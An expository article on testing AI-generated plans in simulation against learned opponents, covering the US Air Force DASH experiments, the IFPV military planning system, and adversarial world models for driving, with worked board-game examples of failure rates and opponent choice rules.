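# Stress-testing AI-generated plans against learned opponents in simulation

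## Plans, simulated opponents and the claims a test can support

A simulated stress test runs a plan inside a computer model of a situation while a second program plays the side that wants the plan to fail. Engineers already test driverless cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems in a similar way, using software that searches for conditions that make them fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) catalogues the methods. In some newer tests, the opposing program uses a model trained on data to predict what the side carrying out the plan will do next, then acts to stop it. Such tests matter more now that AI systems can write plans faster than people can check them. Some of the clearest public figures on that gap come from the US Air Force.

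### The DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments that began in 2025. Software teams, mostly from private companies, build planning tools, and military staff try them in simulated combat scenarios. The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in July 2025 and concerned matching weapons to targets. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the AI tools produced 10 courses of action (candidate plans) in about 8 seconds, while staff using traditional methods produced 3 in about 16 minutes. By those figures the tools were 400 times as fast per plan, but the exact ratio is uncertain because Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, gave a speed-up of only sixteen-fold in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*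 (DefenseScoop, 2025).

Not all of the machine plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gave the example of a tool that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A mistake like that is easy to miss in a plan that otherwise reads well. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official release, reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A reviewer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours for one vendor's output.

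DASH-3, in the autumn of 2025, produced the more striking comparison. The best AI system reached 97% "viability and tactical validity", while people took around 19 minutes and only 48% of their options passed. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports these figures without naming the judges or giving the scoring criteria. The Air Force did the evaluating, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Ohlund told the same outlet that the organisers had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The company with the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on familiar work.

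These accounts of DASH-2 and DASH-3 also don't show how the plans would fare against resistance. DASH-2 used what an officer called a "generic red versus blue" scenario, which included an enemy, but none of the accounts describes an enemy that responded to the generated plans. People introduced even the weather in DASH-3, announcing airfield closures and delays by hand. The Air Force's evaluators counted a plan as viable if they considered it workable, which doesn't establish whether it would have survived someone trying to defeat it.

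The Air Force seems to be moving towards that question. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund said a 2026 experiment "focused on game theory" and went beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". The release gives no viability figures.

Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, describes the decline of a human alternative to simulated opponents, the red teams that attack the reasoning behind their own side's plans. The US Army closed its red-team school in 2021 without naming a successor. Gerber, who served on a red team, argues that AI planning makes such checks more necessary because the software can turn untested assumptions into confident-sounding output.

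### A small example

A board game is enough to define the terms. The board is seven columns wide and five rows high. A runner starts in the middle row of the leftmost column and wins by reaching the rightmost column. A catcher starts on the centre square and can only stay put or move one square up or down the middle column. Both move at the same time, and the runner loses if they share a square. On each turn, the runner has a one-in-ten chance of stumbling, in which case it loses the turn and carries on from the same point on the next.

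A *plan* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out as written. The runner's plan here is two squares up, then six to the right. A stumble delays the sequence without changing it. A *policy* is a rule that chooses each action from what the runner has observed so far, for instance "go right unless the catcher is in the next square, and otherwise step down". A runner with a plan can't react this way, so it will walk into the catcher even when it can see the catcher ahead.

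The *simulator* is the program that computes the next state of the board from the current state and both sides' actions. In symbols,

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t), b(t), ξ(t)),

where s is the state, a the runner's action, b the catcher's, and ξ the chance event, here the stumble. One complete run from the starting position to a win or a loss is a *rollout*. Because of the stumbles, two rollouts of the same plan can end differently.

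A *world model* also predicts future states, but it learns to do so from data. After training on thousands of recorded crossings, it might predict where the runner will stand in three turns without being given the rules. The *opponent model* is whatever chooses the catcher's moves during a test. It may use a world model's predictions or follow a timetable.

There are two ways to score the world model. *Open-loop* evaluation gives it the first turns of a recorded crossing and compares its predictions with the squares the runner then occupied. The predictions don't affect the recording. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the predictions steer the catcher, and the catcher's moves change the board the model has to interpret next. One early error can therefore leave the catcher at the wrong end of the column for the rest of the game, even if the model did well on the recordings.

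### Scripted and learned opponents

Suppose first that the catcher follows a script, moving down to the bottom of the column, up to the top, and down again. A runner that never stumbles enters the middle column in the top row on turn five, when the catcher is one square below, and gets away. A runner that stumbles once on the way arrives on turn six, at the same time as the catcher, and loses. The runner also loses if it arrives on time and then stumbles on that square. In total, the plan fails in about 35% of rollouts.

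If the runner waits two turns before setting off, the catcher has started back down by the time the runner reaches the middle column, and the failure rate drops to well under one in a thousand. The new plan works only because it happens to fit the catcher's timetable, and anyone who tries enough variations against a fixed script will find plans like it.

Suppose instead that the catcher is learned, and that it trained on crossings in which runners who climbed to the top row usually stayed there. It holds the centre until the runner reaches the top row, then goes to the top of the middle column and waits. Both versions of the plan now fail in every rollout.

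*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a military planning system with a learned opponent, likewise objects that a scripted opponent cannot adapt to the plan, which reduces the test to "target-shooting". Scripts are easy to control and repeat, though, and when a plan fails an engineer can read the script to see why. The learned opponent also has a weakness. The catcher above expects a runner in the top row to stay there, so a runner that climbs, goes right and then drops back a row may slip past. The strength of the test depends on what the script's author thought of or, with a learned opponent, largely on what was in the training data. Neither kind of opponent need come close to the *best response*, the behaviour that does most damage to the particular plan.

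### Four claims

People can draw four different conclusions from a test of this kind: that the plan can fail in the simulator, that its failure rate there is below some number, that it cannot fail there, and that it will work in reality.

A single rollout can show that a failure exists, provided the testers record the moves and chance events so that others can replay it. Corso and colleagues call the search for such a failure *falsification*. They write x for a sequence of disturbances, f(x) for the course of events the simulator computes from it, and ψ for the requirement. The goal is to find any x for which f(x) violates ψ. On the board, x is a list of catcher moves and stumbles, and ψ is the rule that runner and catcher never share a square.

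Search methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024). The failure they find may also be very unlikely, so some methods look for the *most likely* failure, the violating x with the highest probability p(x). Against the scripted catcher, that failure is one stumble at the wrong time, which is common enough to worry about.

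A claim about the failure rate needs many rollouts, and it also needs a stated source for them. The quantity is

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}],

the average, over disturbances drawn from p, of a score that is 1 when the plan fails and 0 when it does not. For the board the sum takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a real simulator testers have to estimate it from repeated runs, and when failures are rare they use importance sampling, which generates dangerous cases more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for having done so.

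The difficulty is estimating p. Someone could measure how often runners stumble, but an opponent's behaviour is harder to treat as a frequency, because an opponent chooses what to do and may choose differently once it knows the plan. The same plan on the same board failed 35% of the time against one catcher and every time against another. A failure rate therefore describes a plan and an opponent model together, and readers can learn little from a published rate unless they know what the opponent could do.

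No number of successful rollouts proves that a plan cannot fail. Corso and colleagues note that more sampling without a failure raises confidence, but complete coverage may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. A proof must cover every action open to the opponent and every chance event. This is feasible on the small board. Leaving stumbles aside, the catcher has at most three options on each of eight turns, which gives at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences, and a computer can check them all quickly. Some of them catch the runner, so this plan can fail. Over 200 turns, the number of sequences can exceed 10⁹⁵. *Formal verification* tries to avoid listing sequences by reasoning from a mathematical description of the system, but it often has difficulty scaling to large problems and generally cannot handle large neural networks. When it succeeds, the result holds against every opponent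 the rules allow, and the testers need no opponent model.

"Verification" has several meanings here. In formal methods, it means proof that no failure exists. Huang and colleagues use it for repeated simulated runs against their learned opponent, which can show that a failure exists or help to estimate how often failures occur. The Pentagon applies the word to the simulator rather than the plan. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as checking whether a simulation matches its developer's own description, and validation as checking how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), illustrates the difference with a program meant to add two numbers. Verification checks that the program adds them, and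 validation checks that the sum is correct.

The claim that a plan will work in reality depends on validation, which requires evidence from outside the simulator. The simulated opponent needs this validation as much as the physics does, and the Pentagon's instruction gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether simulated foreign forces are realistic. Even a realistic opponent may not be enough. Gerber distinguishes wargames, which test a plan against an adversary's actions, from red teaming, which tests its assumptions, and notes that a plan can do well in a wargame while resting on false beliefs about logistics, politics or the capacity of partner forces. If the simulator's builders share the planners' belief that a partner force will hold its ground, the simulated partner will do so in every rollout, whatever the opponent does.

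## How one system tests plans with a learned opponent

IFPV, the military planning system that Huang and colleagues described in May 2026, turns a commander's written order into candidate plans and ranks them by how well they do against a learned opponent. Its two halves are MPHA (Multi-Perspective Hierarchical Agents), which writes the plans, and ACSE (Adversarial Cognitive Simulation Engine), which tests them in a simulator called ACTS. All the experiments use the same basic scenario, in which bombers supported by fighters try to destroy a command centre and air defences try to stop them. The attackers correspond to the runner on the small board, and the defenders to the catcher.

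### From an order to a plan

The system starts with the order, written in ordinary language, and a description of every unit's initial location, condition, ammunition and weapons. Three language-model agents then work in turn. The *Pathfinder* searches for routes that fit the order and avoid known threats, and keeps the best few. The *Analyst* runs a quick forecast of each route to estimate its success, likely losses and duration. The *Planner* uses the routes and estimates to write a full sequence of actions for all the aircraft, aiming for the highest overall value within limits on resources and timing.

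Language models can make numerical mistakes in plans like these, so a program with fixed rules checks the result. If it finds a violation, it sends the details back to the Planner, which repairs the plan and submits it again. In symbols,

P(r+1) = Φ(P(r), Δe(r)),

where P(r) is the plan after r repairs, Δe(r) is the information about its violations, and Φ is the Planner's repair step. On the board, a check like this would reject a plan that steps off the edge. It would pass a plan that walks straight into the catcher, because that plan breaks no rule.

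The finished plan is a list of timed actions, such as flying to a waypoint or launching a weapon. Before any simulation, it receives a score from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, including route smoothness and resource use. The weighted total gives a preliminary ranking that involves no opponent.

### What happens in a rollout

The system then loads the plan into ACTS, which computes each new state from the last:

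S(t+1) = T_sim(S(t), a_blue(t), a_red(t), ξ(t)).

This equation has the same form as the one for the board game. The state S(t) now holds every unit's position, health and remaining ammunition, along with momentary events such as shots and hits. The plan supplies a_blue(t), the opponent supplies a_red(t), ξ(t) again represents chance, and T_sim represents the rules of ACTS.

In ACTS, whether a shot hits is random. The probability of a hit falls linearly with distance, from its full value at zero range to a fixed fraction of that value at maximum range, and is zero beyond that. Each rollout runs in steps of a tenth of a second for at most 20 simulated seconds, and ends early if the attackers destroy the command centre or lose all their aircraft.

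A full-length rollout therefore has 200 steps. Huang and colleagues repeat it with different random seeds and average the results. Their appendix lists 100 repetitions.

### How the opponent learns and acts

The opponent runs on Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about eight billion parameters. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on records of ACTS rollouts to predict the units' next movements from the history of an engagement. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

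A language model produces its predictions as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and ordinary training gives every token the same weight. Huang and colleagues wanted the model to care more about the units that decide the outcome. Their EVA-Loss (entity-value-aware loss) is the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Yᵢ|) Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ log P(yᵢⱼ | earlier tokens, Xᵢ; W₀, Θ).

N is the number of training examples. In example i, Xᵢ is the recorded history, Yᵢ is the future that the model has to predict, |Yᵢ| is the length of that future in tokens, and yᵢⱼ is its j-th token. P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, W₀ stands for the original parameters, and Θ for the extra ones. The weight ωᵢⱼ is

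ωᵢⱼ = w_B · I_B(i,j) + w_F · I_F(i,j).

I_B is 1 when the token concerns a high-value unit such as a bomber and 0 otherwise, and I_F is the equivalent for ordinary units. Since w_B is larger than w_F, a mistake about a bomber is penalized more than one about an ordinary unit. If w_B were 3 and w_F were 1, giving the correct token a probability of one half would add about 2.1 to the inner sum for a bomber and about 0.7 for an ordinary unit. Huang and colleagues do not report the weights they used.

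During a test, the opponent chooses its actions by the rule

a_red(t) = argmaxₐ P_Θ(a | S(≤t)),

where S(≤t) is the history of states up to time t, P_Θ is the fine-tuned model's probability for action a given that history, and argmax picks the action with the highest probability. The most probable action need not be the one that does most harm to the plan. The rule also gives the opponent no sight of the plan itself, only of what has happened so far. Taken literally, though, that history includes the attackers' remaining ammunition, which a real defender would rarely know.

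### Why the attackers may not replan

The opponent reacts at every step, but the attackers must stick to their plan. Huang and colleagues impose this restriction so that the result measures the plan alone. If the attackers could replan, a poor plan might score well because of clever replanning, and the testers would struggle to tell how much each contributed. The restriction also makes comparisons between plans from different generators fairer.

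But real forces adapt, and military staffs allow for this when they test plans by hand. In Marine Corps University's *5-32 WG Process*, each turn of a war game includes a friendly action, the enemy's likely reaction and a friendly counteraction. The friendly side gets the extra move because the purpose is to check and refine its plan, but IFPV's attackers have no counteraction.

Planners can also build adaptation into a plan in advance. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, describe a small synthetic benchmark whose plans can contain conditional branches, such as scouting first and then striking or withdrawing depending on what the scouts find. Such a plan is a simple policy. IFPV's plans are fixed lists of timed actions and can't include branches, so its tests can't show whether a branch would have saved the plan.

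Experiments with robots suggest how much revising a plan while it runs can matter, although they involve no opponent. In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote short control programs for a simulated robot arm. The arm completed 35.1% of 57 tasks when the model could look at the scene again and rewrite its program every 50 steps, but only 3.5% when the model wrote the program once and could not change it. Even that single program could respond to sensor readings as it ran, which an IFPV plan cannot do.

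The gap was smaller in *AEROS* (2026), where a robot with a fixed plan succeeded in 70% of 100 trials and one that replanned after every step succeeded in all of them. The experimenters set one kind of disturbance to occur 30% of the time, and the fixed plan failed at the same rate. The benefit of replanning depends on how often something goes wrong that a new plan could fix, so neither result provides a correction for IFPV's figures.

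IFPV's success rates probably understate what a force free to adapt could achieve against the same opponent. Letting the force adapt might also change how the plans rank. A runner who stays in the middle row as long as possible can still go up or down once the catcher commits, while a runner who climbs to the top row early has given up that choice. If both plans fail equally often as written, the test scores them equally, although the first would be more useful to a runner who can see the board.

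### The score, and the penalty for leaving the route

After the rollouts, IFPV combines three averages into a Plan Quality Score:

PQS = λ₁ · MSR − λ₂ · CLA − λ₃ · Φ_norm(ADE).

MSR, the mission success rate, is the share of rollouts in which the attackers destroy the command centre. CLA, for cost and loss analysis, is

CLA = (1/N) Σᵢ (η₁Lᵢ + η₂Cᵢ),

where N is now the number of rollouts, Lᵢ is the attackers' losses in rollout i, Cᵢ is the ammunition they used, and η₁ and η₂ set the relative cost of each. (An appendix expands CLA as "Constraint-Level Accuracy", which can't be the meaning here, since the formula would then penalise plans for being accurate.) ADE is

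ADE = (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖Xᵢ(t) − X_plan(t)‖,

the distance between where the aircraft were in rollout i and where the plan put them, averaged over all rollouts and all T time steps. Φ_norm rescales that distance so that it can sit alongside the other two terms, and λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts. Huang and colleagues use the same abbreviation, ADE, for the world model's prediction error, which compares predicted positions with actual ones. In the PQS it has nothing to do with prediction.

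The score includes deviation as a measure of what Huang and colleagues call "execution robustness". Later actions in a timed plan depend on the aircraft being in the right place at the right time. A bomber that drifts off its route may launch from the wrong position or arrive after its supporting fighters have left. Small errors can also build up. In *An Open-Source, Reproducible Tensegrity Robot that can Navigate Among Obstacles* (2025), slight differences between simulated and physical movement accumulated along a fixed path, and the robot's builders had it plan a new path after every movement. IFPV's attackers can't replan this way, so a large deviation is a reasonable warning that the rest of the plan no longer fits the situation.

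It is a less convincing measure of quality in itself. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, quotes a US Army planning manual in which the measure of a plan is whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, not whether events follow it. A plan that still works after a long detour does well by that standard but loses points in the PQS.

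The metrics may also count aircraft losses twice. Huang and colleagues do not explain what moves an aircraft off its route in ACTS when the attackers follow the plan strictly, or how the formula treats an aircraft once the defenders shoot it down. If the formula keeps comparing the wreck's position with where the plan says the aircraft should be, every loss adds to the deviation, even though CLA already counts that loss.

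How much this matters depends on the λ weights. Suppose plan A succeeds in 70% of rollouts and plan B in 65%, their costs are equal, and their rescaled deviations are 0.6 and 0.2. With λ₁ at 1 and λ₃ at 0.1, plan A leads by 0.01. If λ₃ is 0.2 instead, plan B leads by 0.03. Huang and colleagues don't publish their weights or the PQS of any plan, so readers can't tell whether deviation determined any of their rankings.

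### How good the generated plans were

Huang and colleagues compared MPHA with four general-purpose language models by running each one's plans against the learned opponent in an easy and a difficult version of the scenario. The difficult version had denser defences and more patrols.

| Plan generator | Success, easy (%) | Success, difficult (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPHA | 62.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
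| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.0 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| GLM-5 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

MPHA's plans had the highest success rate, nearly 12 percentage points above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans, but they still failed in 39% of rollouts. Aircraft losses were also slightly higher, with average attrition of 0.84 compared with 0.75 for Gemini's plans.

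Huang and colleagues call the lower of a generator's two success rates its "robust success", and MPHA also has the highest score on this measure, at 60%. This is a narrow test of robustness, since it covers two densities of defence on one battlefield template, with one opponent. The difficulty labels are also doubtful, because the plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded more often in the difficult version than in the easy one.

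The headline figure in the paper's abstract comes from a different experiment, an *ablation*, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. The figure is a 19.4% improvement in mission success over a single language model that writes the whole plan in one step. The success rate was 0.72 for the single model's plans and 0.86 for the full MPHA's, a gain of 14 percentage points, or 19.4% of 0.72. But the opponent throughout was No_Brain, which is weaker, follows rules, and doesn't use the world model. The abstract's other figure for the planner, a 41.7% cut in operational cost, comes from the same experiment and refers to average aircraft losses, which fell from 2.28 to 1.33.

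Huang and colleagues chose No_Brain to keep the opponent's behaviour from affecting the comparison, which is a fair reason when comparing parts of a generator. However, the headline gain is no evidence of how much MPHA's structure helps against the learned opponent that IFPV was built to provide. The table's comparison of 61.0% with 49.3% is closer to that question, but it sets MPHA against separate models rather than a version of MPHA with the agents removed.

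Oddly, removing the Pathfinder in the ablation lowered success to 0.65, below that of the single model. Success was 0.73 without the Planner and 0.77 without the Analyst, so most of the gain appeared only when all three agents worked together. No variant removed only the rule check, so its contribution is unknown.

The version without the Analyst doesn't seem to have produced overly aggressive plans. It lost 1.43 aircraft on average, fewer than any version except the full system. Because it was the quickest to finish, Huang and colleagues suggest that its plans were too aggressive, but it was only 0.03 seconds quicker than the single model.

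### Whether simulation changed the ranking

Huang and colleagues also had a language model, human experts and ACSE each rank seven plans that MPHA had written. The language model ranked the plans from their text, and ACSE ranked them by their results in simulation.

| Plan | Language model | Experts | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
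| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Plan 6 came first in both the language model's assessment and the simulation, and the same plan came last in both. The two results differed most on Plan 2, which read well but took heavy losses in simulation, and Plan 5, which did better in simulation than its text suggested.

The experts' ranking was even closer to the simulation's, differing only in the order of the top two plans. Seven plans can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and only seven of those match the simulation's order at least this closely, so the agreement is very unlikely to be luck.

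Huang and colleagues conclude that expert judgement can't fully replace simulation, citing the disagreement between the two over Plans 1 and 6. Their argument depends on the simulation being right about those two plans, and they offer no outside evidence that it was. The case study better supports the more modest claim that if a simulation can roughly reproduce an expert ranking, it could screen plans when there are thousands of them and few experts. Seven plans are little evidence even for that, and Huang and colleagues do not say how many experts took part or whether those experts had seen the simulation results.

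The results for Plan 7 are also puzzling. It ranked last in the simulation, with the comment that it flew into crossing fire and failed. The paper's comparison of opponents also lists plans numbered 1 to 7, and in that list Plan 7 has the highest success rate against the learned opponent, 73.3%, while Plan 6 has 60.0%.

If the two lists contain the same plans, the simulation ranked its most successful plan last. The PQS might partly explain this, because it also penalises losses and deviation. The comment might also describe a single bad rollout, since a plan with a 73.3% success rate still fails more than a quarter of the time. But the paper doesn't establish that the two lists use the same numbering. Huang and colleagues call both sets "seven representative candidate plans", and they introduce the ranked set as a selection made for the case study, without referring back to the other set,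 so the two results may not conflict. Success rates for the ranked plans would settle this, but the case study gives only their ranks and a short comment on each.

### Limits that the authors name

Huang and colleagues call their testing "high-fidelity" but acknowledge several limitations. ACTS is two-dimensional, so it doesn't model altitude. They propose adding a third dimension, more complex terrain and operations beyond those of air and ground forces. They also want people to review generated plans before they are tested.

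According to the ACTS paper, the opponent relies mainly on predicting trajectories and responding to the current state. It cannot recognise the attackers' intent or detect deception, and the paper leaves both to future work. A plan built around a feint could therefore score well in ACTS because the opponent cannot recognise the feint, and then fail against a defender who suspects one.

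## How an opponent model chooses its moves

An opponent model would need a rule for choosing its next move even if no feint ever fooled it. The rule matters as much as the model's predictions, because opponents with the same predictions can be mild or ruthless depending on the rule.

Write h(t) for the history of a rollout up to turn t, and P(b | h(t)) for the model's probability that the opponent takes action b next. A *most-probable opponent* always takes the likeliest action:

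b(t) = argmax_b P(b | h(t)).

A *sampling opponent* draws its action at random from the predicted probabilities, so an action with a probability of 5% comes up about one time in twenty:

b(t) ~ P(· | h(t)).

A *best-response opponent* ignores what opponents usually do. It takes the plan p and searches for the policy β that defeats it most often:

β*(p) = argmax_β F(p, β),

where F(p, β) is the plan's failure rate against β in the simulator.

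Suppose catchers in the recorded games on the small board stayed in the centre four times out of five, and otherwise went straight to the top row and waited. A runner who follows the top row always gets past the most-probable catcher, which never leaves the centre. The sampling catcher stops the runner in about a fifth of rollouts, and the best-response catcher stops the runner every time.

Finding the best response is fairly easy here because the runner's plan is fixed, so the search only has to optimise one side's moves.

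### Winning on average, losing at worst

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose the opponent has three possible responses, x, y and z:

| Response | Model's probability | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| y | 28% | 80% | 65% |
| z | 2% | 10% | 60% |

Against a sampling opponent, the expected success rates are

A: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 85.6%,

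B: 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 64.9%.

Plan A comfortably beats plan B. It also wins by 90% to 65% against a most-probable opponent, which always plays x. But a best-response opponent plays z against either plan, and then B wins by 60% to 10%.

The average is the right measure if the opponent keeps behaving as it did in the records and doesn't know which plan is coming. In that case, even a large error in the 2% estimate for z wouldn't matter much, because z has to reach about 31% before B becomes the better choice, assuming x and y keep their relative proportions. The worst case is the right measure if the plan might leak or the same opponent will face it repeatedly, since anyone who has seen plan A a few times has good reason to switch to z.

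Running more rollouts doesn't solve the problem. An opponent that always plays its most probable move never plays z, however many rollouts the testers run. An opponent that samples its moves plays z in about 2 of every 100 rollouts, so z hardly affects A's overall score. To notice the weakness, testers would have to break the failures down by the opponent's response.

### What IFPV's opponent imitates

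IFPV's published rule describes a most-probable opponent, and the model behind it was trained to predict accurately rather than to harm the plan. In the example above, this opponent would play x, and plan A would rank first.

The opponent model can still produce hostile moves. If the defenders in the training records moved towards the bombers and fired when they came within range, the most probable action will usually be hostile. Huang and colleagues also say the opponent predicts where the most important aircraft will go and allocates its firepower accordingly. A rule that aims weapons at the bombers' predicted positions is hostile even if the model supplying those predictions learned only to predict.

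The learned opponent raised the average suppression rate, the share of rollouts in which the plan fails, by 31.8% compared with a rule-based opponent. That makes it a harder test than the rule-based one, but the comparison doesn't measure how far it falls short of a best response. The model learns by imitation, so if a script controlled the defenders in the training rollouts, the model will have learned the script's blind spots along with its tactics.

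### Reactions to plans that nobody has tried

Imitation also has difficulty with new plans. A model fitted to records learns how opponents reacted to the plans people chose, and the records may not contain the reasons for those choices.

Suppose the catcher is tired in half the games and alert in the rest. Experienced runners can tell which by watching the warm-up, but the recordings leave it out. These runners climb to the top row in 90% of games against a tired catcher and 10% of games against an alert one. When a runner climbs, a tired catcher reaches the top in time in 20% of cases, and an alert one in 90%.

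Nine in ten of the recorded climbs were against a tired catcher, so the catcher reached the top in time in only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27% of them. A model that fits the recordings perfectly will predict 27%. But a fixed plan to climb goes ahead whether or not the catcher is tired, so the catcher will reach the top in time in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% of games.

The 27% is an *observed* prediction, and the 55% is an *interventional* one. In symbols, with w for whatever affects the outcome but is missing from the history h,

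P(y | h, a) = Σ_w P(y | h, a, w) P(w | h, a),

P(y | h, do(a)) = Σ_w P(y | h, a, w) P(w | h).

Here y is the outcome, and do(a) means that someone imposes action a from outside instead of choosing it based on w. For the two to agree, the recorded action must carry no information about the world that is not already in the history (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*).

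Giving the model the action as an input is therefore not enough. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) applies it to a car turning left at a junction. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change what the other drivers do, so a model has to predict a different future for each, including the actions the recorded driver didn't choose.

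Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on a third type of prediction, the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in a particular recorded episode if the driver had acted differently. Counterfactuals would suit a review of a past operation, but a new plan has no recorded episode to go back to, so testing it calls for an interventional prediction.

IFPV is partly protected from the warm-up problem. Its opponent sees the full state of the simulator, which leaves little room for a hidden w, and testers could remove what remains by assigning plans at random when they generate training data. They couldn't do this with records of real operations, because commanders pick plans they expect to work against the defender in front of them. Those records will tend to make the chosen plans look better than they are.

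Random assignment doesn't help with a plan that resembles nothing in the training data, though. The model has to extrapolate, and it still returns a most probable action even if the data contain no evidence about how a defender would react.

### Training an opponent to win

The alternative is to reward the opponent for defeating the plan. *Learning an Adversarial World Model for Automated Curriculum Generation in MARL* (Hill, 2025) did this in a simple game where an attacker sends units down a grid towards four defenders. Stronger units use more of the attacker's energy. Both sides learned together over 500 games, and the attacker's training did not penalise poor prediction.

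By the end, the attacker's usage rate for flanking, which means threatening both sides of the grid at once, was 94.0%, compared with 10.3% for an attacker choosing at random. Hill also trained an attacker against defenders that moved at random. It won quickly, in 14 steps on average, but its flanking rate was only 13.7%, presumably because simpler tactics were enough. The experiment was small, with a single main training run, but it suggests that any learned opponent that has met only poor plans may be a weak test of a good one.

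*Adversarial World Modeling* (AWM), from Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, starts with a predictive model, as IFPV does, and then retrains it to attack. The setting is driving. A planner controls one car, and a world model trained on driving logs controls the rest of the traffic. Nie and colleagues set the two against each other in a *min-max game*:

max over π_plan, min over π_awm and A_s, of E[U_s(π_plan, π_awm, A_s)], subject to |A_s| ≤ K_max.

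U_s is the planner's score in traffic scene s. The score rises with progress and falls with collisions and other safety violations. E is the average over scenes, which the planner π_plan maximizes and the traffic model π_awm minimizes. A_s is the set of attacking vehicles, and K_max is the limit on their number, which is two in the experiments. Without a limit, every vehicle on the road could converge on the planner's car. A further constraint keeps the planner close to its original behaviour so that it doesn't lose its ability to drive in ordinary traffic.

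Each of the other vehicles has a role, either background or attacker. The network adds a learned signal for the role to its internal representation of the vehicle, but vehicles in both roles choose from the same set of possible movements. One model can therefore produce both normal and hostile traffic, and researchers can change one vehicle's role without changing the others.

The system chooses attackers by first running the scene with every vehicle in the background role and looking for vehicles that could pose a realistic threat. It selects a main attacker and a possible partner. It then estimates whether the partner would make things worse for the planner, and uses a single attacker if that seems unlikely.

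When two vehicles attack together, the training process has to work out how much each contributed. AWM does this by replaying the scene with roles switched:

Δᵢ = U(A without i) − U(A),

Δ_team = U(all attackers switched to background) − U(A).

Each attacker's reward is a weighted sum of its own Δᵢ and Δ_team. Suppose the planner scores 90 with no attackers, 85 when only the first car attacks, 88 when only the second does, and 60 when both do. The second car alone lowers the score by only 2 points. But removing it from the pair raises the score from 60 to 85, so its Δᵢ is 25, while Δ_team is 30, the drop from 90 to 60. Nie and colleagues call this *counterfactual credit*. The replays are interventions that driving logs can't provide, but the replayed traffic comes from the learned model and is only as accurate as that model.

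Solving both halves of the game at once tends to be unstable, so the researchers train the two sides in two stages. They first train the attackers against a fixed planner, Plan-R1, then train the planner against the frozen attackers, giving extra weight to the attacks it handles worst compared with the original planner. In their comparison, alternating between training the two sides took 2.35 times as much computing, and one of three runs failed.

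Nie and colleagues tested seven planners on difficult scenes from nuPlan, a driving benchmark, first with normal learned traffic and then with AWM's attackers. The mean score fell from 70.24 to 67.46 out of 100. Plan-R1 had the largest drop, from 75.86 to 71.71, which makes sense because the attackers had learned against it. The retrained planner fell from 77.67 to 74.53. It beat Plan-R1 by 2.82 points with the attackers present, but it already led by 1.81 points in normal traffic, so much of the gain was general improvement rather than resistance to attack.

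These drops are small for adversarial traffic. They came mostly from slower progress and narrower safety margins, and two of the planners had slightly better collision scores under attack.

### Strong opponents and plausible ones

AWM's attacks are mild partly by design. Nie and colleagues compared them with attacks from more aggressive search methods, which disrupted the planner more but made the traffic less realistic. Forcing two vehicles to attack in every scene had a similar effect. The researchers chose a compromise between disruption and realism because a planner learns little from unrealistic traffic.

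An opponent with no restrictions can make a test useless. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from a game in which players earn rewards by collecting coins. An unrestricted adversary learned to ruin the game by collecting none. Every tested policy then scored zero, so the test could not show which was better. Adversaries that had to behave rationally did find differences between the policies.

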